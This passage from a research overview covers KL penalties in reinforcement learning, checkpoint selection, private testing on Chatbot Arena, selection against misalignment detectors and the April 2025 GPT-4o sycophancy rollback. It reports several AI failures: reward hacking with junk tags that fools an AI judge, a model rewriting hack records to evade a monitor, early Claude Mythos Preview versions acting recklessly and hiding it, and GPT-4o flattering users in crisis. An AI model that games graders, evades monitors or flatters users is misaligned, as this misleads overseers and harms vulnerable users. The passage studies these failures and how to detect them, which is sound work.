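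Teams also measure the divergence differently. Lambert's sample code adds up the log-probability differences over all the tokens in an answer, while *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a paper on a model for catalyst research, averages them. For the 300-token answer above, averaging would make the penalty 300 times smaller at the same β. The starting point can differ too. The 0.04 in the table is the weight on a penalty for distance from the recent version of the model that wrote the training answers, so that penalty does not hold the model near a fixed starting point.

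The notation also varies between papers. Gans writes λ for the coefficient, and *Learning to Discover at Test Time* also uses β for a number that multiplies the reward, so a larger β lets the model move further from its starting point. An outsider can learn little from a published coefficient without knowing the reward scale, how the team computed the divergence, and which reference model it used.

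### Recipes without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, name GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as examples. According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. But Ackermann and colleagues cite a 2025 Kimi recipe as keeping the penalty for stability.

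The main reason to drop the penalty when training with an automatic checker is that the checker is harder to fool than a reward model, so drift from the starting point is less risky and the penalty mostly slows learning. Dropping it also saves the compute needed to run the reference model on every answer. Lambert writes that most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which relies on a learned reward, still used the penalty as of 2026.

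*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a recipe for training agents that work through a computer's command line. Lambert, a co-author, reports that a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the team set β to zero.

Agents like these have a different problem with drift. To save time, one set of processors generates answers while another updates the model, so the answers often come from a slightly outdated version. The two sets also run different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. These mismatches accumulate over a long task. In the Tmax experiments, instability grew when tasks took more than ten turns and was absent when they took fewer than five.

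The recipe therefore limits the gap between the model that writes the answers and the model being updated. For each token, the algorithm compares the probabilities the two models assign and ignores the token if they differ too much. It uses the difference between the probabilities, whereas PPO uses their ratio. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, it triples, but the difference is only 0.0002, so the algorithm can safely learn from that token.

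PPO's own limit on each update works like a penalty. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, proved that a KL penalty between successive versions of a model, with a coefficient that varies by sample, reproduces PPO's updates exactly. Their experiments used simulated robots, not language models. PPO's limit restricts only the size of each update, so a model can still move far from its starting point over many updates.

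Even without a penalty, a model trained with reinforcement learning tends to stay near its starting point, because it learns from answers that it already gives. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model among the many ways to solve a new task. In their experiments, how far the model diverged from the original on the new task predicted how much it forgot of its old tasks, with an R² of 0.96. This tendency is reassuring, but it is not guaranteed. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an objective with β = 0 contains no reference to the original model, so it does not penalize forgetting.

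Removing the penalty entirely can also reduce variety. Suppose a model has three correct ways to solve a problem and uses them 6, 3 and 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for any correct answer. With a tiny penalty, the formula multiplies all three by the same factor, so the trained model uses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. With no penalty, any mixture of the three earns full reward, so the mixture the model ends up with depends on the training process. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model then collapses onto whichever correct strategy was most probable at the start. So even a developer with a perfect checker has some reason to keep β slightly above zero.

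### Evidence on whether the penalty helps

The main reason to doubt that the penalty is needed is Gao and colleagues' finding that it acted much like stopping earlier. If this held generally, a developer could set β to zero, watch the divergence, and stop at the same point using less computing time.

Experiments by Ackermann and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least when the reward is easy to exploit. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes and searched for the best strength of each method. In the chat tests, an AI judge compared the model's answers with reference answers. In the math tests, the reward came from either fixed rules or a small AI judge, and the researchers measured the percentage of problems the model solved.

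| Test and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Chat, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Chat, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Math with rules, 0.5 billion | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Math with rules, 1.5 billion | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Math with AI judge, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Math with AI judge, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

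In the last row, the model trained without a penalty did far worse than before training, when it solved 37.5 percent of the problems. Models trained against the judge without a penalty had learned to fill their answers with brackets and web-page tags that interfered with its grading. With fixed rules instead of a judge, the penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller one's score by 8 points, which fits with many developers of reasoning models choosing to drop it.

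The chat results are harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' results, because Ackermann and colleagues stopped all of those runs early. If the penalty were only a substitute for early stopping, it should have added little, but it added 4 to 9 points. The two experiments differ in models, algorithms and tuning, so neither refutes the other. Still, Gao and colleagues were probably right to be cautious about their settings.

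Gradient regularization, the method in the last column, doesn't use a reference model. It penalizes a large gradient, which means that slightly changing the model's parameters would change the average reward a lot. The idea is that many hacks depend on an exact trick and lose their reward when the model changes slightly, while good answers still score well. The method added little time to training. It raised the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per step, while writing the answers took 7.4 seconds. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if the reward model is wrong over a broad region. A general preference for longer answers could well be such an error.

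The same team tested reference resets, which keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current one. In theory this only weakens the penalty, because each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(reward/β) again, so i rounds have the same solution as one round with β/i. In practice, resets did better than any β the researchers tried. On a summarization task, they raised the share of summaries that a gold reward model preferred to human-written ones from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 54.1 to 70.2 percent for the smallest Qwen model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no gain (82.5 against 82.0 percent). The researchers attribute the improvement to the long training between resets, during which the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the answers the model was giving.

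Such numbers depend heavily on the rest of the setup. Ono and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, used the same task, Pythia model size and gold reward model, but their run with an ordinary penalty reached only 21.0 percent, up from 15.7 percent before reinforcement learning. With β = 0.01, the run's gold reward peaked at a divergence of about 100 and then fell, so a penalty within the usual published range did not prevent over-optimization.

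The safe amount of divergence also differs between models. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on summaries, replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for varied answers. At a low learning rate, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily without collapsing. The 2.8-billion-parameter model reached similar divergences but was severely over-optimized. They ran each configuration only once, so the middle model's result could be partly chance. Still, a company that capped divergence at 20 for one model would have little reason to expect that limit to suit its next one.

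In the same experiments, runs with a KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate ten times higher. Limiting the size of each step did not keep the 2.8-billion-parameter model from drifting into over-optimization, even when the researchers cut PPO's permitted change per step to as little as 0.01 percent. The KL penalty pulls the model back harder the farther it moves from its starting point, which a limit on step size does not do.

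The penalty may also make a developer's other tests more reliable. *GUI-Libra* compared scores on recorded tasks, which take little compute, with success in live apps. The scores matched live success much more closely for models trained with a penalty than for those trained without one. A team that removes the penalty to speed up learning may therefore find it harder to tell from recorded tasks which saved version is best.

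### When the reward has heavy-tailed errors

Holding a model close to its reference works only if the model has to move far to exploit the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out a case in which the model can exploit the reward while staying close. Whether this is possible depends on the tail of the reward model's errors, or how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

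Suppose training raises the probability of some kind of answer from q under the reference model to a larger but still small p. This adds roughly p × log(p/q) to the divergence. If the reward model overrates these answers by t points, it also adds p × t to the average reward. With light-tailed errors, the chance of an error larger than t under the reference model falls at least as fast as exp(−t), up to a change of scale. For a given p, log(p/q) therefore grows at least in proportion to t, so exploiting larger errors requires correspondingly more divergence.

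With heavy-tailed errors, the chance of an error of t points or more falls more slowly, for instance as 1/t². Errors of a million points or more then have a probability of one in a trillion. If training raises that to one in 10,000, the average reward rises by at least 100 points, while the divergence rises by less than 0.002. The other 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before. A developer would see a huge gain in reward and almost no drift, but the model would be no more useful than when it started. A larger β does not help, because with errors like these the total Z in the formula is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy for training to approach.

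The paper also finds that weakening the penalty does lead to higher true quality if the errors have light tails and are independent of true quality. When the researchers searched existing reward models for extreme scores, the results were consistent with light tails. The heavy-tailed case is therefore mainly a warning about rewards that developers may use in future. Today, the independence condition is more likely to fail. In Gans's example, no error is large, but the worst answer still takes over because the reward overrates it most.

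### Limiting the damage or repairing the proxy

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, accept that staying near a reference model can be useful, but object that it also suppresses valuable improvements and hides "the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". They prefer to change the reward. Their method assumes that the reward model could be wrong by up to a certain amount, and looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret within that limit. In practice, this adds a bonus for high-scoring answers that the model seldom gives. The method's best gold reward during training was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. It has no KL penalty, but one version still uses KL divergence to decide how much reward error to assume.

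No value of β, the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, makes a reward model more accurate. Ouyang and colleagues found a related limit when they tried to reduce their alignment tax, the loss of performance on standard benchmarks after alignment training. Raising β to 2.0, a hundred times their usual value, did not remove the tax. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning worked better.

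But repairs such as fresh human comparisons or extra reward models are expensive and never fix every error. A KL penalty needs only the reference model and one number, and it offers some protection against errors that nobody has found yet. Ono and colleagues proposed a repair of their own and found that it did not remove the need for a penalty. Their method gives less weight to answers whose reward judgment would flip after a small change to the reward model. With β at 0.01, it raised the win rate from 21.0 to 60.0 percent, but with β at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed whether or not they used the method. Keeping some penalty therefore seems the better choice when the reward is learned.

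The penalty gives much less protection against faults that the reference model already has. In the two-answer version of the restaurant question, moving from 20 to 80 percent flattery at β = 0.05 incurs a penalty of only about 0.04 reward points, which will hardly slow the change if the reward model scores the flattering answer two points higher. By the formula, keeping flattery below 80 percent would take a β above 0.72, which would restrain every other two-point improvement just as strongly.

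## Choosing which checkpoint to release

Training usually leaves a developer with several versions of a model, and only one goes to users. Choosing among them is a form of optimization, like best-of-n sampling, even though it doesn't change any model's parameters. If the developer chooses by a score that is a flawed proxy, the version with the highest score may have earned it because of the flaw.

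### How candidates arise

A single run of 1,000 steps produces 20 candidates if the team saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, although neighboring checkpoints differ little. Candidates from separate runs differ more, because the team may have changed the data, the weights on the reward signals, β or the random seed.

Merging produces new candidates without more training. The developer averages two models with the same architecture parameter by parameter, so a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. This works best when both models started from the same earlier checkpoint. Averaging several checkpoints from the end of a run smooths out random differences between them, and averaging models from different recipes can combine some of their strengths. The developer can also weight the two models unequally, so trying nine splits, from 10–90 to 90–10, turns two candidates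 into eleven. A merged model does not necessarily behave like an average of the original two, so the team has to test it from scratch even if both originals passed.

Automatic tests can be run on every candidate, while conversations with staff and trials with users are practical only for a few. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the candidates that remain at the end are usually about equally good overall, but each does best on different tasks, so the final choice is a compromise. A clear lead on one prominent test can then tip the decision.

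### How much pressure a choice applies

Gao and colleagues, like many other researchers, took log n − (n − 1)/n to be the exact KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. For n = 16, the bound is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84.

The true figure can be much lower than the formula gives. If a model has only two possible answers and gives each half the time, always choosing the better one produces a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. The divergence can't exceed that however large n becomes, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice in n attempts, as is common with long answers.

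The proof covers answers that a developer draws independently from one fixed model. It also applies to whole models if they are independent draws from one training process, such as 16 runs that differ only in their random seed. In that case, the choice can shift the mix of models that the process would release on average by at most 1.84. This bound doesn't limit the distance between the released model and its reference model, which depends on training and could be large for all 16 candidates. The proof also doesn't cover successive checkpoints from one run, or recipes that a team adjusted after seeing earlier scores, because those candidates are not independent.

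Picking one of n independent candidates can make any kind of outcome at most n times as likely. If one run in 1,000 produces a model that has learned to deceive its graders, a developer who picks the best of 16 runs will release such a model at most 16 times in 1,000, even if the deceptive model always wins. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because thousands of updates can turn a very rare behavior into the model's usual one. Choosing among 16 models is also much weaker optimization than best-of-16 sampling, because the developer chooses once for all the model's answers instead of once per prompt.

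### The winner's curse

Choosing the highest scorer from even a modest number of checkpoints tends to inflate the winning score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good checkpoints and picks the one with the highest score. If the random errors in the scores follow a bell curve, there is an 82 percent chance that at least one score is more than one standard deviation too high, and the winner's score is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

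The last column of the table applies the calculation to AlpacaEval, using the Olmo team's standard deviation of 1.24 points.

| Equally good candidates | Average error in the best score, in standard deviations | The same error on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.8 points |

Choosing the top scorer still makes sense when candidates differ in true quality. If true quality varies as much as the random error in the scores, the best of ten will on average score about 2.2 standard deviations of true quality above the average candidate, and half of that lead will be real. The developer gets a better model than a random pick would give, but not as good as its score indicates.

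Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions gives a score free of selection bias, as long as the developer does not switch to a different checkpoint because of the result. A bias in the grading, such as a preference for long answers, still carries over to the new test.

### Private testing on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Singh's team, which included several researchers at the AI developer Cohere, found that companies were testing unreleased models on the site under false names. The team counted 27 such models from Meta in the weeks before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for models that can process images raised Meta's total to 43. The researchers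 identified the models by asking each one which company had made it. This method is not foolproof, according to TechCrunch's *Study accuses LM Arena of helping top AI labs game its benchmark*.

To see how much private testing could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both final candidates inside the company. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

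The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points in each direction. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard deviation was about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good models would score about 20 points too high. The paper's simulations give larger gains, but the reported figures are inconsistent. The main text reports about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary reports about 100 points from testing 10. The gains also depend on how much the variants differ in actual quality, and the researchers did not have the scores of Meta's private models.

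In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, objected that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It also pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink toward zero as new votes came in. By the table above, a gain of 11 points from 50 candidates implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, roughly half that of the Aya copies. So the two sides disagree more about how many votes a model typically has when its score attracts attention than about the statistics.

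LMArena also denied that companies could choose which score to disclose. Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances* reports LMArena's statement that the leaderboard lists only the score of the model a company releases. This is a weak defense, because a company can still benefit from selection by releasing its top-scoring variant. In its response, LMArena announced a change that addresses the problem more directly. If a company has tested more than ten models in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has collected 2,000 new votes. A company that tests exactly ten models avoids the label, although its best score could still be about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

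The two sides also disagreed about fairness. Sara Hooker, a co-author of the study, told TechCrunch that only a handful of companies knew private testing was available. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time and to publish every score permanently. LMArena rejected publishing scores for models the public cannot use.

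LMArena argued that it is good to help companies find their best models. This is true if visitors' votes measure what users need, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that voters on the site tended to prefer answers that endorsed invalid moral claims. Collecting new votes corrects a score that was high by chance, but it doesn't remove this preference.

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately respond when TechCrunch asked about the study. Earlier that month, Meta had commented on a related controversy over its Llama 4 model Maverick, which had reached second place on the leaderboard with a score of 1417. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version" that differed from the model it released. A spokesperson said that Meta experiments with "all types of custom variants", and the head of its generative AI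 group denied that the company had trained on test sets. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to voters.

mjtsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that the released version ranked 32nd. Meta had probably tuned the experimental version for conversation and never gave users the model that had earned the score. Luck among equally good candidates could hardly explain a drop of 30 places. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's report on the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun also said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama.

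Private testing can also supply training data, because a company can collect the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues increased their share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by running three variants instead of one. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned a model on a mixture containing 70 percent Chatbot Arena data. Its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, was 49.9 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for a model trained without that data. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result does not establish how much the data would help with human voters.

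### Selecting with an alignment test

A developer may also have a test for misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The developer can use the test as part of the training reward, or save it until the end of training and discard any model that fails. Both methods favor models that pass, but *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that they differ in how much they reduce the test's reliability.

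In the post's hypothetical, a developer has a long list of training ideas, only 10 percent of which produce an aligned model. An alignment test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model's parameters is enough to make it pass.

If the developer adds the test to the training reward, training will probably find that small change. A misaligned model then passes but stays misaligned, and the chance that a passing model is aligned remains about 10 percent. The post presents this result as likely, not mathematically certain, because it depends on the path training takes.

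If the developer instead trains each model without the test and checks it at the end, the results for 100 models are as follows.

| | Models | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 9 |
| Misaligned | 90 | 9 |

The developer discards each model that fails the test and tries another idea until a model passes, which takes between five and six attempts on average. Half of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so the model the developer keeps has an even chance of being aligned. The test remains informative because nothing in training pushed the models toward passing it.

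The post compares this to finding a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. This works well when asking strangers without warning, but announcing the sentence in advance and offering a million pounds attracts people who look up the translation.

A 50 percent chance of misalignment would still be alarming, and according to the post, the real numbers could be worse. If 1 percent of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, selection raises the chance of alignment to only about 2 percent. Combining several independent tests would help. The calculation also requires the test's error rates, which developers may not know. *Calibrating alignment evals* gives the example of a 97 percent pass rate, which is much weaker evidence if the test catches 60 percent of problems than if it catches 99 percent.

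### When repeated selection wears out the test

The calculation assumes that each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, objects that all the attempts rely on the same people, data and general methods. Each failure is therefore evidence that the remaining ideas are worse than the developer had hoped.

Suppose there are two equally likely cases: an easy one, in which 20 percent of attempts produce an aligned model, and a hard one, in which none do. The average is still 10 percent, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. That chance falls to 38 percent if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 21 percent if it comes on the tenth. The test is the same, but a long series of failures makes the hard case more likely, and in that case any model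 that passes is misaligned. Anyone judging the released model would therefore need to know how many earlier ones had failed.

Money is another constraint, since each training run in the reply's hypothetical example costs $10 billion. With the original numbers, a developer who can afford three runs has a 55 percent chance that all three fail. If they did, the developer would have to release a model that failed, lower the passing mark or give up the release.

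Real teams also choose their next idea by looking at why a model failed, rather than at random. They then change the recipe and test again, often aiming for the highest score instead of a simple pass. The original post acknowledges that this is closer to ordinary validation in machine learning than its own example is, and that such a search can overfit. It argues that in practice overfitting is a much smaller problem here than with direct training.

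Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it decided not to release generally, gives some evidence on how repeated attempts weaken a detector. The company took records of reward hacking that its training monitor reliably caught and had the model rewrite them to avoid detection. After one attempt, the monitor still caught every hack often enough to flag a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts over ten rounds and could see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor no longer caught about 40 percent of the hacks often enough to do so. The experiment does not separate the effect of the extra attempts from that of the feedback. It also used rewritten records instead of newly trained models, and Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically hard because the company does not train against the monitor.

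Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* suggests that developers could study ways to remove misalignment by repeatedly checking against their detectors, or even training against them, and that this would be more useful with more robust detectors. A detector that is harder to fool can withstand more of this checking and training.

Training on a test is sometimes the better choice, as *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* shows with Bayes' rule:

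odds that a passing model is aligned = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

In the original example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test and the ratio of pass rates is 9, so the odds after a pass are even, or 50 percent. Suppose that training on the test made it useless, with a ratio of 1, but raised the share of aligned models to 60 percent. The developer would then do better than by saving the test for the end. According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake good values and its own values may still be easy to change. However, the developer could no longer use the test to check the result and would need other evidence that the share had risen to 60 percent.

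### Snapshots that companies tested or retrained

Companies sometimes test snapshots from partway through a run as well as the final model. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes a check for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic sampled 1,000 records from the final model, two partly trained snapshots, and a version trained only to be helpful. Another model graded the records, and a researcher who reviewed the suspicious ones found no explicit case in Opus 4.6. The company also looked into tests on which scores had fallen sharply from earlier to later checkpoints, because such a drop might mean that a model had begun to hide an ability.

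Anthropic changed Mythos Preview's training after trying an early version internally. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare incidents in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task, and a few in which earlier versions seemed to conceal what they had done. Anthropic then added reinforcement learning tasks that tempted the model to give itself extra access, destroy things while cleaning up or working around an obstacle, or go beyond its assignment. It penalized the model for doing any of these. In some tasks the bad action had already happened, and the model learned to admit it and avoid making things worse. The tasks gave no reward for finishing the job, because such a reward could have taught the model to misbehave more discreetly.

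Anthropic designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not adjust them in response to evaluation results. In general, it uses audits and monitoring to find a problem, a simple test that recreates the problem to guide the repair, and training data from other sources to make the repair. It keeps the audits and monitoring out of the repair work so that they can serve as a held-out test of the new version.

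This prevents direct training on the audits, but it doesn't entirely prevent selection for versions that pass them. When an audit reveals a fault, the company makes a new version, audits it in similar ways, and can repeat the cycle until it is satisfied. Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting a model in response to evaluations can have much the same effect as training on them, though it judges this risk to be low for Mythos Preview. The most concerning early behavior appeared during complex internal use rather than in the evaluation suite, so a version could have passed the suite while still behaving badly in such use. Because Anthropic did not copy those internal settings into training, better behavior there would be good evidence that the fix had generalized.

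A technical error also broke this separation by giving the reward code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much this changed the final model, but thinks it plausibly affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without revealing its reasoning.

Anthropic decided against retraining the model for some problems, including its tendency toward whistleblowing, because it had not studied the causes of that tendency well enough to be confident of a principled fix.

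## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. The episode is the best-documented case of an optimization decision, mainly because of two accounts. OpenAI published a post-mortem on May 2, a week after the release. Six months later, the New York Times published an investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Neither account is neutral, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and much of the newspaper's version relies on the memories of people who would not give their names.

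### Changes that looked harmless one at a time

OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff typically tested many small changes to the training separately, combined them in a single model, and evaluated that model for launch. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy.

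One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

The company did not give the weights, but invented numbers show how separate tests can miss such a problem. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. With one new signal at 15 percent of the total weight, the frank answer still leads by 0.85 − 0.45, or 0.40 points. With both, the primary signal's share falls to 70 percent and the flattering answer leads by 0.90 − 0.70, or 0.20 points. A team that tried each signal alone would have seen training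 favor the frank answer both times. (OpenAI named only one new reward signal, so its other changes may have worked differently. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.)

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler cause, reporting that OpenAI's teams found the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects two further explanations from staff. Joanne Jang, the head of model behavior, said that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Most of these explanations involve user feedback, but OpenAI described no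 experiment that removed one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed.

Users' tastes would have influenced the model even without the thumbs signal. People involved in the training said that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and used the users' choices to train updates to GPT-4o, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, To Vima's reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from February 2026.

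### How HH won

Choosing a version to release is also a form of optimization, and here it pushed in the same direction as the training. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes, then kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The company then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different groups of users and comparing the results. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

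OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't mention the other candidate models or the daily return rate, but it does list usage patterns as one of the things A/B tests measure. These tests also count thumbs up and thumbs down, so the A/B test was a poor check on an update trained partly to earn thumbs up.

Return visits have a different weakness because they can increase for bad reasons as well as good ones. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT and oversaw the update, had introduced audience measurement in early 2023, and by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important yardstick. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended it to the reporters by saying that a returning user has found ChatGPT "useful enough to come back to", which is often true. But when OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month, those with the worst mental and social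 outcomes were on average the heaviest users. The study doesn't establish that heavy use does harm, since unhappy people may simply use a chatbot more.

OpenAI explained that none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, and that the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Its research on mirroring and emotional reliance was not yet part of launch review. Yet OpenAI had already instructed its models not to flatter users in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave, as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

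### Whether anyone flagged the flattery

The accounts differ most on what OpenAI knew before launch. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. It added that some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific objection from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which ran the "vibe check". A member of the team told them that HH had felt off, was too eager to keep the conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

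Both accounts could be literally true. OpenAI's sentence covers only hands-on testing, which might not include discussion in a Slack channel. The same passage acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The newspaper's story places the channel before the launch but gives no date for it and quotes no messages. Still, three employees described the channel, and OpenAI's wording is narrow enough to fit what they said, so the newspaper's version seems more likely. If it is right, staff had named a specific fault, and the post-mortem made their concern sound vague.

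Later retellings go further than the original investigation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team warned against the release, but the investigation doesn't report that the team asked anyone to stop it.

### The launch and the rollback

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", when the evaluations and the A/B test looked good. It released the update and later called this "the wrong call". Neither account names the person who approved the release. Turley oversaw the update but may not have made the final decision.

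The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. He is right about HH, but that doesn't mean OpenAI should always side with the testers. They have presumably had doubts about versions that turned out fine, and OpenAI has not said how often. A better response would have been to check their doubts before launch by giving HH and the version already in use the same few hundred prompts and counting the flattering answers.

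OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It later wrote that it had not proactively announced the update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted about it on X and claimed an improvement in "both intelligence and personality".

Complaints started right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. According to Georgetown Law, another user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and the model praised them for speaking the truth. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night. The change took effect quickly because it required no new training. On Monday, OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

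### The return to GG

OpenAI also had to choose which version to return to when it rolled back the update. It picked one from late March that staff called GG. The company's public posts described GG as more balanced than HH. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. They also report that GG had improved in math, science and coding, and that OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains by going back further. To Vima also reports that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

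The case for GG was that it had been in use for a month, so it was unlikely to bring new surprises, and that an older version would have been worse at work many people relied on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that the company also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, but acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. Outsiders cannot judge how good the trade-off was, because neither the posts nor the investigation gives a sycophancy score for HH, GG or any older version.

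This second decision may well have mattered more than the first. HH was available for less than a week, while GPT-4o stayed the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to the hospital and three died. The reporters don't break the cases down by version, and at least one of the conversations had turned to suicide in March, before the update, so the figures can't show how much harm an older version would have avoided.

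### How the facts came out

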